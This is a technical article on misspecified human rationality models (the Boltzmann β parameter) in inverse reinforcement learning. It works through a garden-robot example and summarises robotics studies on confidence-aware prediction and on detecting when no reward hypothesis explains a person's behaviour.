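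*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a wrong β is the only misspecification to which the Boltzmann model is robust in the strong sense. If a learner assumes β = 1 when the true value is 0.25, it infers a reward a quarter of the true size, but the ranking of policies stays the same. A model that assumes the human never makes mistakes isn't robust to any misspecification, even in the weak sense.

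The results are much worse for two other assumptions, the discount factor (how much less a reward counts the later it arrives) and the dynamics (what each action leads to). If the learner has either slightly wrong, the theorems no longer guarantee even the same optimal policies. The distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. Even the smallest error in either assumption removes any guarantee that the distance is below 0.5.

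A wrong discount factor distorts the inferred reward. Suppose new grass needs 30 days without footsteps, and a good lawn is worth 4 units to the owner, but she discounts the future by 5% a day. The lawn is then worth only 0.86 units to her today, less than the 1 unit she gains by crossing. A robot that assumes she discounts by 1% a day will conclude that she values a good lawn at about 1.16 units instead of 4, no matter how many walks it sees.

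These theorems describe what a learner concludes from unlimited data, as Skalse and Abate state, but not what it believes before then. With only a few observations, β determines how far one choice moves the posterior, and the robot may drive over the grass before later walks correct the error.

The theorem also assumes that the learner can change the size of the reward freely, which a robot with a fixed list of hypotheses can't do. Suppose the robot considers three possibilities: the owner prefers the path by 4 units, prefers the shortcut by 4 units, or doesn't care. She actually prefers the path by 4 units but takes the shortcut on 27% of her walks, so her true β is 0.25. If the robot assumes β = 1, a preference of 1 unit would match this rate, but that isn't on its list. Of the three hypotheses, "doesn't care" fits best. After ten walks, the odds against the truth are typically about 55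 to 1, and more data make them worse. The candidate rewards in the gridworld experiments all had length 1, so changing the reward's size couldn't compensate for a wrong β there either.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) states this condition explicitly. Its learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, and the main guarantees assume that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. An appendix shows that an expert whose true β differs from the assumed one behaves exactly like an expert with the assumed β and a rescaled reward, θ′ = (β_true/β_assumed) θ, where θ is the list of numbers that defines the true reward. The rescaling accounts for the mismatch only if θ′ is no longer than the maximum length the learner allows. θ′ can exceed that maximum only when the learner underestimates β, because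 overestimating β makes θ′ shorter than θ.

The learned reward then transfers to the other environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour would. The expert loses some value by choosing with the wrong amount of noise, and more demonstrations cannot remove this loss. The loss grows at most in proportion to (β_true/β_assumed − 1)², so halving a small mismatch reduces the bound to a quarter.

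The guarantee also requires the rescaled reward to be very close to the true one. With the settings used in the experiments (100 steps and an assumed β of 20) and a reward of length 1, the two can differ by at most about one part in 200,000. This is a worst-case condition, and learning may well succeed when it isn't met, but the proof doesn't cover cases where the designer is wrong about β by a factor of two.

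### Fitting β without a known reward

Calibration is often impractical, so a system may have to estimate β from the same choices it uses to infer the reward. Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over the unknown reward. For each value of β, the system computes the probability of the observed choices under each reward hypothesis, weights it by that hypothesis's prior probability, and adds up the results.

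This can work because the consistency of the owner's choices is evidence about β. If she takes the path on 15 of 20 walks, and the robot's only hypotheses are a preference of 4 units in one direction or the other, the best explanation is that she prefers the path and errs a quarter of the time, which gives a β of about 0.27. The estimate depends on which hypotheses the robot considers. If she takes each route ten times, she may be choosing carelessly between routes that matter to her, or she may not care which one she takes. More walks of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations.

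A consistent mistake is harder still, because it looks like a careful preference. If an owner crosses the lawn on all 20 walks out of habit, the robot will infer both the wrong reward and a very high β, and its model will fit her behaviour perfectly. A person who wants to spare the lawn and has a β of 1 also behaves exactly like one who wants the shortcut and has a β of −1, meaning that she reliably picks the worse option. The robot needs an assumption to rule out the second explanation.

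More flexible human models make the problem worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) about learning the reward and the human model together from one stream of behaviour. If a learner favours the simplest combination of the two, there are always degenerate solutions that explain the behaviour without recovering what the person wants. The learner therefore needs some knowledge from outside the data, such as a calibration reward, a question the person is known to answer reliably, or a limit on how irrational the person can be.

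### Separate noise models for each kind of feedback

Fitting a separate β for each kind of feedback still assumes that the Boltzmann formula suits them all. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) instead gives each kind its own likelihood and trains a neural network to approximate the posterior. Comparisons and demonstrations keep the Boltzmann form, each with its own β. For ratings, the model adds noise to a trajectory's total reward and divides the result into grades at thresholds it learns. Designers can set the noise parameters in advance or infer them under a prior.

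Because all the likelihoods refer to the same reward, designers don't have to decide by hand how many comparisons one demonstration is worth. The noise parameters determine this weighting, so a wrong value gives one kind of feedback too much influence. Baur and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were noisier than the model assumed. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for nearly optimal behaviour, and each is an average over ten runs in a gridworld with a cliff.

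| Feedback that was noisier than assumed | That feedback alone: before → after | All four kinds together: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 |

The system had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals, but only one demonstration. Making that demonstration noisier than the model assumed still reduced the combined score to 38. Some of the decline may come from the worse demonstration itself rather than the wrong assumption, and the experiment can't separate the two because it has no condition in which the model knows about the extra noise. Either way, the other 384 pieces of feedback didn't compensate. In a second gridworld, the combined score fell from 100 to 50.

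The model for stop signals introduces a different risk. At each step, the probability that the person intervenes is

1 − exp(−λ × D)

where D is the accumulated cost of the robot's mistakes so far, with older mistakes discounted, and λ measures how unforgiving the person is. If the robot has made no mistakes according to some hypothesis, D is zero under that hypothesis, and so is the probability of a stop. Suppose the robot is driving along the path and the owner stops it because a child has run in front of it. Under the lawn hypothesis the robot was doing everything right, so with exact calculation this one command eliminates the hypothesis, whatever the value of λ. Fitting λ can't prevent this. The model would need some probability of stops that have nothing to do with the robot's mistakes.

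### When people and situations differ

A single β can also hide differences between people. Suppose half of a manufacturer's customers err on 1.8% of their walks and the other half on 27%, with 4 units at stake. The pooled error rate is about 14%, which gives β = 0.45, less than the average of the two groups' values (0.63). A robot with a new owner and no calibration data on her should treat her first crossing as 6-to-1 evidence against the lawn hypothesis.

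Her later crossings should count for less than that, because they also suggest she may be one of the careless customers. If the robot averages over both values of β, three crossings give odds of 69 to 1. If it uses the pooled β for every crossing, they give about 213 to 1. The pooled value is correct for one choice by a random customer but overconfident for several choices by the same customer. Calibrating β separately for each owner, as in the study with seven people, avoids the problem.

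One person's β can vary too, from situation to situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learner that wrongly assumes a constant β can still recover the optimal policies with unlimited data, as long as the person's most likely action is always the best one. The learner isn't guaranteed to rank the other policies correctly, because that guarantee requires β to be the same in every situation.

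With little data, the error can be large in either direction. Suppose the owner reads her phone on 10% of her walks and then takes either route with equal probability, whichever she prefers. On her other walks, she takes the wrong route once in a thousand times. Her overall error rate is about 5%, so a robot with one fitted β counts every crossing as 19 to 1 evidence against the lawn hypothesis. A robot that could see the phone would learn nothing from a crossing made while she was reading, and would count any other crossing as 999 to 1 evidence.

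## Estimating confidence in the human model during use

A robot that could see the owner's phone could identify which crossings to ignore. Most robots can't detect why a person has a lapse, but they can detect that their recent choices have stopped fitting the model. A system can therefore assign a probability to each possible value of β and update those probabilities after every action, instead of fixing β in advance.

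### From rationality to model confidence

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies confidence estimation to a quadcopter drone that has to cross a room without hitting a person walking there. The drone predicts her movements with the Boltzmann model, assuming that she is heading straight for a goal. Suppose she steps around spilled coffee that the drone doesn't know about. A drone with a high fixed β keeps expecting her to walk in a straight line and may fly too close to her.

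She is behaving sensibly; the problem is that the drone's model leaves out the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore reinterpret β as model confidence, a measure of how well the model explains what the person is doing now. The formula stays the same, but calibrating β once is no longer enough, because the model can fit one person well and another badly, or fit the same person well until she reaches the spill.

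The drone could also try to repair its model, for example by learning a new goal. But Fisac and colleagues point out that with limited sensors and data, a robot can refine its model only so far during use before it overfits. A single confidence value is much easier to estimate from a few steps.

To avoid collisions, the drone widened its predictions of a person's movement when β, its confidence in the human model, was low, and narrowed them when β was high. In reward learning, a lower β also makes each human choice weaker evidence about the person's reward.

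### How the update works

In the drone's model, the value of a step is minus its length, minus the distance that then remains to the goal. If the goal is far away, a one-metre step towards it has the highest possible value. The value of a one-metre step sideways is about 1 lower, and that of a one-metre step backwards is 2 lower.

The drone measures the person's position, works out which action she took, and applies Bayes' rule to β:

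b′(β) = P(u | x, β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) b(β′)

Here u is her action, x is her position, and b and b′ are the probabilities of β before and after the action. A continuous range of β would take too long to update in real time, so Fisac and colleagues use about ten values, each a fixed multiple of the one before.

If β can only be 0.05 or 10 and she can move in four directions, a step towards the goal has a probability of 26% at β = 0.05 and almost 100% at β = 10, so it favours the high value by 3.8 to 1. A sideways step has a probability of 25% at β = 0.05 and 0.005% at β = 10, so it favours the low value by about 5,500 to 1. A single sideways step can therefore undo the confidence built up over several steps towards the goal.

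The drone then predicts her future positions under each β and averages the predictions, weighted by the current probability of each β. If her goal is also unknown, the drone can track a probability for every combination of goal and β. When there are too many combinations to track, Fisac and colleagues suggest using a single best estimate of the goal and updating only the probabilities of β.

### Why old evidence has to fade

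Without a further step, a long run of predictable behaviour would make the system slow to notice a change. Suppose the garden robot considers three values of β (0, 1 and 3) and starts with a probability of one third on each. It watches the owner make choices where it already knows the right answer, such as walking around a flower bed instead of through it, with 4 units at stake each time. After 100 correct choices, the probability of β = 0 is below 10⁻³⁰. If the model then stops describing her at all, she has to choose wrongly 21 times in a row before β = 0 becomes more probable than β = 1.

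Fisac and colleagues avoid this by treating β as something that can change over time. Between observations, they smooth the probabilities slightly towards a uniform distribution, so that older actions count for less. One simple way to do this is

b(β) ← (1 − ε) b(β) + ε / N

where N is the number of β values and ε is the probability that β has been drawn afresh since the last step. (This ε is a reset probability, and has nothing to do with an error floor.) With ε = 3%, each of the three values always has a probability of at least 1% before the next choice. After the same 100 correct choices, a single wrong one now raises the probability of β = 0 to about 63%.

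The right reset probability depends on how often the system updates. At 3% per step, the belief drifts halfway back to uniform in about 23 steps without new observations. Those steps take about three weeks for a robot that sees one walk a day, but about a quarter of a second for a system that updates a hundred times a second.

### The quadcopter experiments

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own destination. The quadcopter could fly at up to 0.25 metres per second in a space 3.66 metres square, while the people walked at about 1 metre per second. Its planner added a margin for how far the quadcopter might stray from its plan, then rejected any point on a route where the predicted chance of a collision exceeded 1%.

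The researchers tested three set-ups, with 16 walks in each. In the first, people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew. In the second, they also had to walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. In the third, they visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the drone's list of goals. In each set-up, the researchers compared inferred confidence with two fixed values of β, 0.05 and 10.

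| Set-up | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, no obstacle | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unseen spill | Larger with inferred β than with either fixed value | Shorter with inferred β |
| Unknown third goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

The spill result is the most useful, because inferring β improved both safety and speed. But the two fixed values are deliberately extreme, and an intermediate value, or one fitted to a few recorded walks, might have narrowed the gap. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone, and the drone's model assumed that they wouldn't.

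The drone with β = 0.05 came closer to people in the spill test than the drone with inferred confidence, even though low confidence is supposed to make a robot careful. The 1% threshold may be the reason. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance that she is in a given square 0.3 metres wide, the size of the zone the drone has to avoid around her, is only 0.7%, which is below the threshold. The margin for tracking error makes the real zone larger, but a very vague prediction can still put little probability on any one place. The garden robot has a similar threshold and asks about the lawn only if the lawn hypothesis has a probability above 2.5%. In both cases, whether low confidence makes the robot careful depends on the rule it uses to decide when to act.

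The planner also treats the risk of a whole route as the risk at its most dangerous moment. A route with ten moments of 0.9% risk would pass, although the total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

### Later versions

The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), keeps the same approach and connects it to reachability analysis, which computes every position a person or vehicle could reach. It ends with a demonstration of a real quadcopter flying in the same space as a pedestrian.

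Other researchers have changed what the confidence estimate controls. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) infer both the person's rationality and how she and the robot influence each other, then use the result to limit which human actions a safety check has to consider. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the idea to other vehicles on a motorway, with five values of β and a memory of only the last two time steps. Its β scale is reversed, so an infinite β means ignoring the prediction model.

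In language-model training, changing β as Horter and colleagues propose weights each comparison by how faithfully it should reflect the annotator's true preference.

The most recent successor for robots is *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026). Earlier versions handled at most two people and ran so slowly that robots had to move slowly. Lu and colleagues simulate 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor, which gives about 125 predictions per second for one person. Their robot drove among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, at up to 1.1 metres per second. It maintained a joint probability distribution over five values of β and up to 21 goals.

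When several people were in the room during the trials, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, so the researchers excluded fast movement from the predictions for anyone the camera saw standing still. They also reset the belief to uniform whenever someone left a goal, which is a stronger form of smoothing, applied when behaviour is likely to change. Some near misses still occurred, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. The experiments measured speed and demonstrated the system but didn't compare inferred with fixed confidence, so the 2018 tests are more direct evidence that inferring β helps.

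### Averaging over β on the lawn

None of these experiments tested whether a robot retains the correct reward hypothesis. The lawn example shows what to expect. Suppose again that β is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3, the two reward hypotheses start at even odds, and 4 units are at stake. The owner crosses once.

| β | Probability of crossing, shortcut hypothesis | Probability of crossing, lawn hypothesis |
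|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |
| Average | 0.827 | 0.173 |

The evidence ratio is 0.827/0.173, or about 4.8 to 1, which leaves the lawn hypothesis with a probability of 17%. With β fixed at 1, the ratio was 55 to 1 and the probability was 1.8%. The robot has to average the probabilities rather than β, because the average β is 1.33, and fixing β at that value would give a ratio of about 207 to 1.

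Almost all of the protection comes from β = 0. If the probability of β = 0 is w, then under the lawn hypothesis the owner crosses with a probability of at least w/2, because a person who chooses at random crosses half the time. The evidence ratio therefore cannot exceed

(2 − w) / w

which is 5 when w is one third. This ceiling doesn't depend on the stakes. If the owner has just reseeded the lawn and 12 units are at stake, the ratio is still 5, whereas a fixed β of 1 gives about 163,000.

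As with the manufacturer's new customer, further crossings count for less than the first. If the lawn hypothesis is true, there is a 97% probability after the first crossing that the owner is choosing at random, so each further crossing can at most roughly double the odds against the hypothesis. After three crossings, those odds are about 17 to 1. With the usual penalty of 0.1 units per question, the robot keeps asking about the lawn until the fifth crossing, whereas with β fixed at 1 it stopped after the first.

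This only works if the robot keeps a joint belief over β and the hypotheses. If it tracks them separately, it can't represent that she either wants to spare the lawn and is choosing carelessly, or wants the shortcut and is choosing well. Three crossings then give odds of about 163 to 1 in favor of the shortcut, instead of 17 to 1. Lu and colleagues avoid this by giving each goal its own distribution over β in their robot.

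### After a good record

The ceiling starts at 5 and rises with every choice that the model explains well, because each such choice lowers the probability of β = 0. Suppose that before the crossing, the robot has watched the owner make some correct choices about the flower bed. These choices are evidence about β but not about the lawn, so the two reward hypotheses stay at even odds.

| Earlier correct choices | Ceiling | Evidence ratio of one crossing | Lawn hypothesis afterwards | Evidence ratio with 3% smoothing |
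|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.8 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 11% | 8.1 |
| 5 | 123 | 60 | 1.6% | 39 |
| 10 | about 3,800 | 117 | 0.8% | 54 |
| 1,000 | practically none | about 163,000 | 0.0006% | 64 |

Four correct choices are enough to stop the robot from asking about the lawn after a crossing. After a thousand, it behaves like the robot with a fixed β of 3. The protection is therefore weakest for people with a good record, whose lapses are the most surprising.

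This is partly right, because a crossing by someone who has proved reliable is stronger evidence than a crossing by a stranger. But the robot has learned only that she is careful around flower beds, and if β never changes, it must assume that she is equally careful everywhere and always will be. It cannot represent an owner who is usually careful but is distracted today.

Smoothing makes that possible because it always leaves some probability that β has just changed. With a 3% reset, the evidence ratio of one crossing is about 64 however long her perfect record is, which is still too high for the robot to ask its question. A 10% reset lowers the ratio to about 25, and the robot asks, but resetting so often also makes it discard useful evidence about how careful she is. An error floor gives more direct control because it caps the ratio whatever her record.

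The robot could smooth the reward hypotheses as well as β. Fisac and colleagues allow for this in their drone because a person can change her goal while walking. In the lawn example, a 3% reset would return each hypothesis to a probability of at least 1.5% before the next observation, so neither could be permanently eliminated. This makes sense for goals that change from minute to minute, but if the owner has wanted to spare the grass for years, the reset mostly discards evidence.

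### Choosing the values and their starting probabilities

The designer now has to choose a list of β values and a prior over them, instead of a single β. For a first observation, this choice can matter as much as the choice of β did. In the next table, 4 units are at stake, the initial probability of β = 0 varies, and the remaining probability is split equally between β = 1 and β = 3.

| Initial probability of β = 0 | Ceiling | Evidence ratio of one crossing | Lawn hypothesis afterwards |
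|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 1/3 | 5 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 1/10 | 19 | 16 | 5.8% |
| 1/100 | 199 | 71 | 1.4% |
| 0 | none | 110 | 0.9% |

The robot asks about the lawn in the first three cases but not in the other two. If 12 units are at stake, the ratio in the last row rises to about 325,000, because nothing on the list then allows for errors that occur regardless of the stakes.

A logarithmic scale has this weakness too, since it can't include zero. With ten equally likely values of β spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 10, one crossing gives an evidence ratio of 5.4 when 4 units are at stake, similar to the three-value case. But the ratio rises to 12 with 12 units at stake and to about 1,500 with 100. A designer who wants a firm ceiling on the ratio has to add β = 0 to the list and decide how probable it is.

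Gaps in the list of β values can also keep the robot from learning. Suppose the owner crosses the lawn on 8 of 30 walks. Under the lawn hypothesis, β = 1 predicts a crossing on only 1.8% of walks, so a robot that considers only 0, 1 and 3 settles on β = 0. That value means she chooses at random, and random choices carry no information about her preferences. The robot therefore stays at even odds, even though she took the path on the other 22 walks. If the designer adds β = 0.25 to the list, the same 30 walks give odds of about 31 to 1 in favour of the lawn hypothesis.

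More data usually reduces the influence of the prior if one of the listed values describes the person well. If none does, more data may not help. The statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen warn against relying on Bayes' rule to learn such a parameter when the model is wrong.

### When the person is consistent but wants something else

Suppose the path was flooded on exactly those 8 days, as in the wet-path example. The owner's preferences would then explain all 30 walks, but the robot has no hypothesis about wet feet, so it mistakes her consistency for carelessness.

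The low β prevents premature collapse for the robot with the short list, because the lawn hypothesis stays at 50%. But the robot has learned nothing from a month of purposeful behaviour, and another month will not help. The returning walkers in the third quadcopter set-up posed the same problem. They were heading straight for a place missing from the drone's list, and lower confidence could make the drone's predictions vaguer without revealing where the walkers were going.

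Vague predictions are often good enough for a drone that only has to keep its distance, but less so for a robot that has to find out what someone wants. Unless commands have their own β, a low β will also make the garden robot treat the owner's order to stop as random. But if the estimated β is low under every hypothesis, the robot can at least take this as a sign that its list of hypotheses is incomplete.

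Even that sign can be missing if the path floods seven days in a row, because the robot then sees only seven crossings. The shortcut hypothesis explains them perfectly, so the probability of β = 0 falls from a third to under 1%, and the odds against the lawn hypothesis reach about 242 to 1. With β fixed at 1, the odds would be 1.4 trillion to 1, so averaging over β makes it far easier for the robot to recover when the path dries out. Until then, though, the robot is highly confident in its model and wrong about what she wants.

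## Detecting that no available hypothesis explains the behaviour

After seven wet days, the garden robot was highly confident in the shortcut hypothesis, and its reward posterior could not have shown that something was missing. Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which discards how badly all the hypotheses predicted what happened. The posterior therefore shows only which of them did best.

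Suppose the owner can also reach the gate by a long detour behind the shed. Under the lawn hypothesis, the path scores 4, while crossing and the detour both score 0. Under the shortcut hypothesis, crossing scores 4, the path 0 and the detour −4. One week she takes the detour five days in a row to feed a neighbour's cat, a motive neither hypothesis covers. At β = 1, a detour has a probability of 1.8% under the lawn hypothesis and 0.03% under the shortcut hypothesis, so each detour favours the lawn hypothesis by 54 to 1. After five detours, the odds in its favour are about 440 million to 1. But even under the lawn hypothesis, the probability of five detours in a row is only about 1 in 580 million.

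### A threshold on β

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to detect that no available hypothesis explains the corrections people make by pushing a robot arm. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. Both papers use Fisac and colleagues' interpretation of β as model confidence, but apply it to what the person wants instead of where she is walking.

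Each reward hypothesis is a list of weights θ on features of the motion, such as the arm's distance from a table. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β and updates it after each demonstration x:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β)

Every θ has length 1, which fixes the reward scale and so makes values of β comparable across hypotheses. The robot raises a flag if

argmax_β b′(β | θ) < ε for every θ

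For each hypothesis, the robot finds the most probable value of β if that hypothesis were true. It flags that no hypothesis explains the behaviour only if every one of these values is below the threshold ε, which means that even the best hypothesis makes the person look careless.

In the garden example, let β be 0, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let ε be 0.5. After one detour, β = 0 has a probability of 95% under the lawn hypothesis and over 99% under the shortcut hypothesis, so the robot raises the flag. The joint belief also makes the robot less likely to become confident in a wrong hypothesis, because every hypothesis predicts the same behaviour at β = 0 and the posterior over hypotheses therefore stays close to the prior. After five detours, the lawn hypothesis still has a probability of 50%.

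One detour could also be a slip. If she then takes the path three times, β = 1 becomes the most probable value under the lawn hypothesis and the flag disappears. If she takes the path whenever she doesn't detour, the flag persists only when detours make up more than about 27% of her walks. A designer who wants fewer false alarms can therefore wait for several observations before acting on the flag.

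### Demonstrations with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. Each reward hypothesis weighted three features: how efficient the motion was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and whether it came too near a laptop. They allowed each weight to be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which gave 19 distinct hypotheses, and used nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The Boltzmann formula also needs a set of alternatives, so they generated 1,500 other motions by optimising randomly chosen rewards. They say they cannot justify this sampling method theoretically, although it worked well in practice.

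Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When the researchers asked them to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct hypothesis. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 pooled, the posterior favoured the correct hypothesis more strongly than after a single good demonstration, but the most probable β fell from 100 to about 1.

Two poor demonstrations can have this effect because one value of β has to cover all 12. At β = 100, a motion only 0.1 units worse than the best is about 22,000 times less probable. At β = 1, it is only 1.1 times less probable. If a designer had set the threshold at 3 after looking at single good demonstrations, the pooled data would have triggered a flag even though the hypothesis space included the laptop feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold on a few simulated motions, but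 the simulated set would need realistic mistakes and a realistic number of demonstrations.

The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's features. The posterior spread almost evenly over the 19 hypotheses and favoured the lowest values of β, indicating that none of the hypotheses explained the demonstrations well. Pooling the demonstrations strengthened this result.

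It did less well when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table over the whole motion, so the best motion drops straight to the tabletop and then skims along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot's model treated as far from optimal, and a single demonstration left the robot uncertain about what they wanted. Using all 12 demonstrations together, it identified the correct hypothesis with a reasonably high β. The feature was on the robot's list, but the robot's designers had defined closeness differently from the people who demonstrated it.

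### Corrections in real time

The joint update is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues estimate β first and then the reward.

Suppose the robot's hypotheses include the arm's distance to the table but not its distance to people. Someone pushes the arm away from her body, and the push happens to lower the arm slightly. A standard learner infers that she wants the arm closer to the table. But if that were her aim, she could have pushed straight down with less effort.

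The robot measures the push u and works out how it would change the planned motion and the known features. It then computes u*, the weakest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. Among all the pushes with that effect, the model assumes that people prefer weaker ones, with probability proportional to exp(−βλ‖u‖²), where λ sets how much they dislike effort. After an approximation to the denominator, the log-likelihood of the observed push is

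−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose a push has two dimensions, down and sideways, only the downward part changes the distance to the table, and λ is 1. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways wastes little effort, so β̂ is 4. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives 0.06. But the estimate depends on strength as well as direction. Doubling the first push to 6 down and 1 sideways lowers β̂ from 4 to 1. An impatient person's behaviour may therefore seem harder to explain than that of a gentle person who wants the same thing.

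The robot still has to decide how low is too low. Bobu and colleagues introduce a hidden variable E, which is 1 if the known features explain the correction and 0 if they do not. They collect corrections for which they know the answer, and fit one distribution of β̂ to the explained corrections and another to the unexplained ones. During use, Bayes' rule turns each new β̂ into a probability for E. The weights then change by

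θ̂′ = θ̂ − α p (Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

Here Φ(x_R) contains the feature values of the robot's planned motion, Φ(x_D) contains those of the motion after the push, and α is the learning rate. The factor p is the probability that E = 1, given both β̂ and the observed change in the features. The standard method assumes p = 1, whereas at p = 0 the robot learns nothing. If a given β̂ is four times as common among unexplained corrections, and the change in the features favours neither explanation, p is 0.2 and the robot makes a fifth of the usual update. (Because p also depends on the new weights, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.)

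This update adds a setting that designers can easily get wrong. For unexplained corrections, the model treats the new feature values as random noise around the old ones, and the designer has to choose how widely that noise spreads. If the spread is extremely wide or extremely narrow, p goes to 1 and the robot again learns from every correction. Bobu and colleagues chose the value with the help of their labelled corrections, and note that they cannot yet automate this step.

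### Two studies of corrections

In the first study, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once during a task to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during the task. The researchers then computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about various subsets of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was trying to change (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017).

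That result shows that the averages differ, but an F value of this size means the difference explains only about 2% of the variation in β̂. β̂ stayed close to 0 for unexplained corrections but ranged widely for explained ones, because some people pushed less efficiently than others. A high β̂ is therefore good evidence that the robot's hypotheses can explain a correction, but a low one can come from either a missing feature or a clumsy push.

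In the second study, 12 people corrected a robot while it was learning. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's hypotheses included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Each person used both the standard method and the one that estimates β.

| Measure | Relevant feature missing | Relevant feature known |
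|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No detectable difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total change in the weights during learning | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No detectable difference (p = 0.16) |

Regret here means the difference in features between the robot's final motion and the motion the researchers asked participants to teach. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not find the robot any better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, as one would expect, since the method can't teach the robot a feature it lacks.

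The result for known features is encouraging, but 12 people are too few to rule out a modest loss. The 2020 article reports the same two studies as the 2018 paper, so it does not replicate them.

### What the flag misses

In another test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but stood in a different place. Some of their motions also happened to avoid the laptop. For these, the robot inferred a high β, assigned high confidence to the laptop hypothesis and raised no flag. Other people took the shortest route that avoided their bodies, ignoring the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β as before. When the researchers pooled all 12, the laptop hypothesis came out slightly ahead, but with less confidence than in the original laptop test.

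Seven wet days in a row all mislead the garden robot in the same way. On dry days she would return to the path, which would show that she wants dry feet rather than the shortcut. Bobu and colleagues conclude more generally that a robot needs many varied observations, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain them all. They leave open how a robot should seek that variety.

A larger hypothesis space makes it harder to detect that every hypothesis is wrong, because one of them is more likely to fit the behaviour anyway. On the original two-route lawn, each choice is the best one under one of the two hypotheses, so only inconsistency across several choices can indicate that neither hypothesis explains the behaviour.

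However, inconsistency has more than one cause. Suppose the owner crosses on 8 of 30 walks, with 4 units at stake and no detour available. If the robot considers β values of 0, 0.25, 1 and 3, the most probable value is 0.25 under the lawn hypothesis and 0 under the shortcut hypothesis. The robot raises a flag if its threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.1. Either way, it can't tell whether she is careless or crosses only when the path floods. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of how people choose. The flag shows that some part of the combined model is wrong, but identifying which part requires other evidence.

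### Comparing predictions with random choice

A designer can also check a system that uses a fixed β. Before each choice, the system assigns a probability to each option, and afterwards it records the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose. The total, in bits, measures how badly the system predicted the choices. If the total is higher than that of a model that gives every option the same probability, the system would have predicted better by ignoring its theory of what the person wants.

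Random choice between two routes gives 1 bit per walk, or 30 bits for the 30 walks. Under the lawn hypothesis, the total is 47 bits at β = 1 and 25 bits at β = 0.25. The overconfident model therefore fails the check, and lowering β appears to fix it. Lowering β is the right fix if the owner is careless. But if she crosses only when the path floods, the adjusted model passes even though it still omits her reason for crossing. Random choice is such a weak baseline that a model can do better and still leave out something important.

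The system has to make its predictions before it sees the choices, because with many hypotheses and values of β it can always find some combination that fits the past behaviour of someone who chose by flipping a coin.

Statisticians use posterior predictive tests to look for more specific failures. The system draws hypotheses from its posterior, simulates the behaviour they predict, and checks whether the real behaviour would look unusual among the simulations. Someone has to choose which aspect of the behaviour to compare. The lawn hypothesis with β = 0.25 easily passes a test on the total number of crossings, because it predicts about 8 crossings in 30 walks.

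Suppose instead that the designer looks at when the crossings happened. If the path was flooded for eight consecutive days, all eight crossings form a single run. Given eight crossings in 30 independent walks, the chance of this is about 1 in 250,000, so the assumption of independence fails the test even if the robot has no data on rain. If the wet days were scattered, the robot could detect the pattern only if it recorded the weather. The chance that eight crossings fall on exactly the eight wet days is about 1 in 5.9 million.

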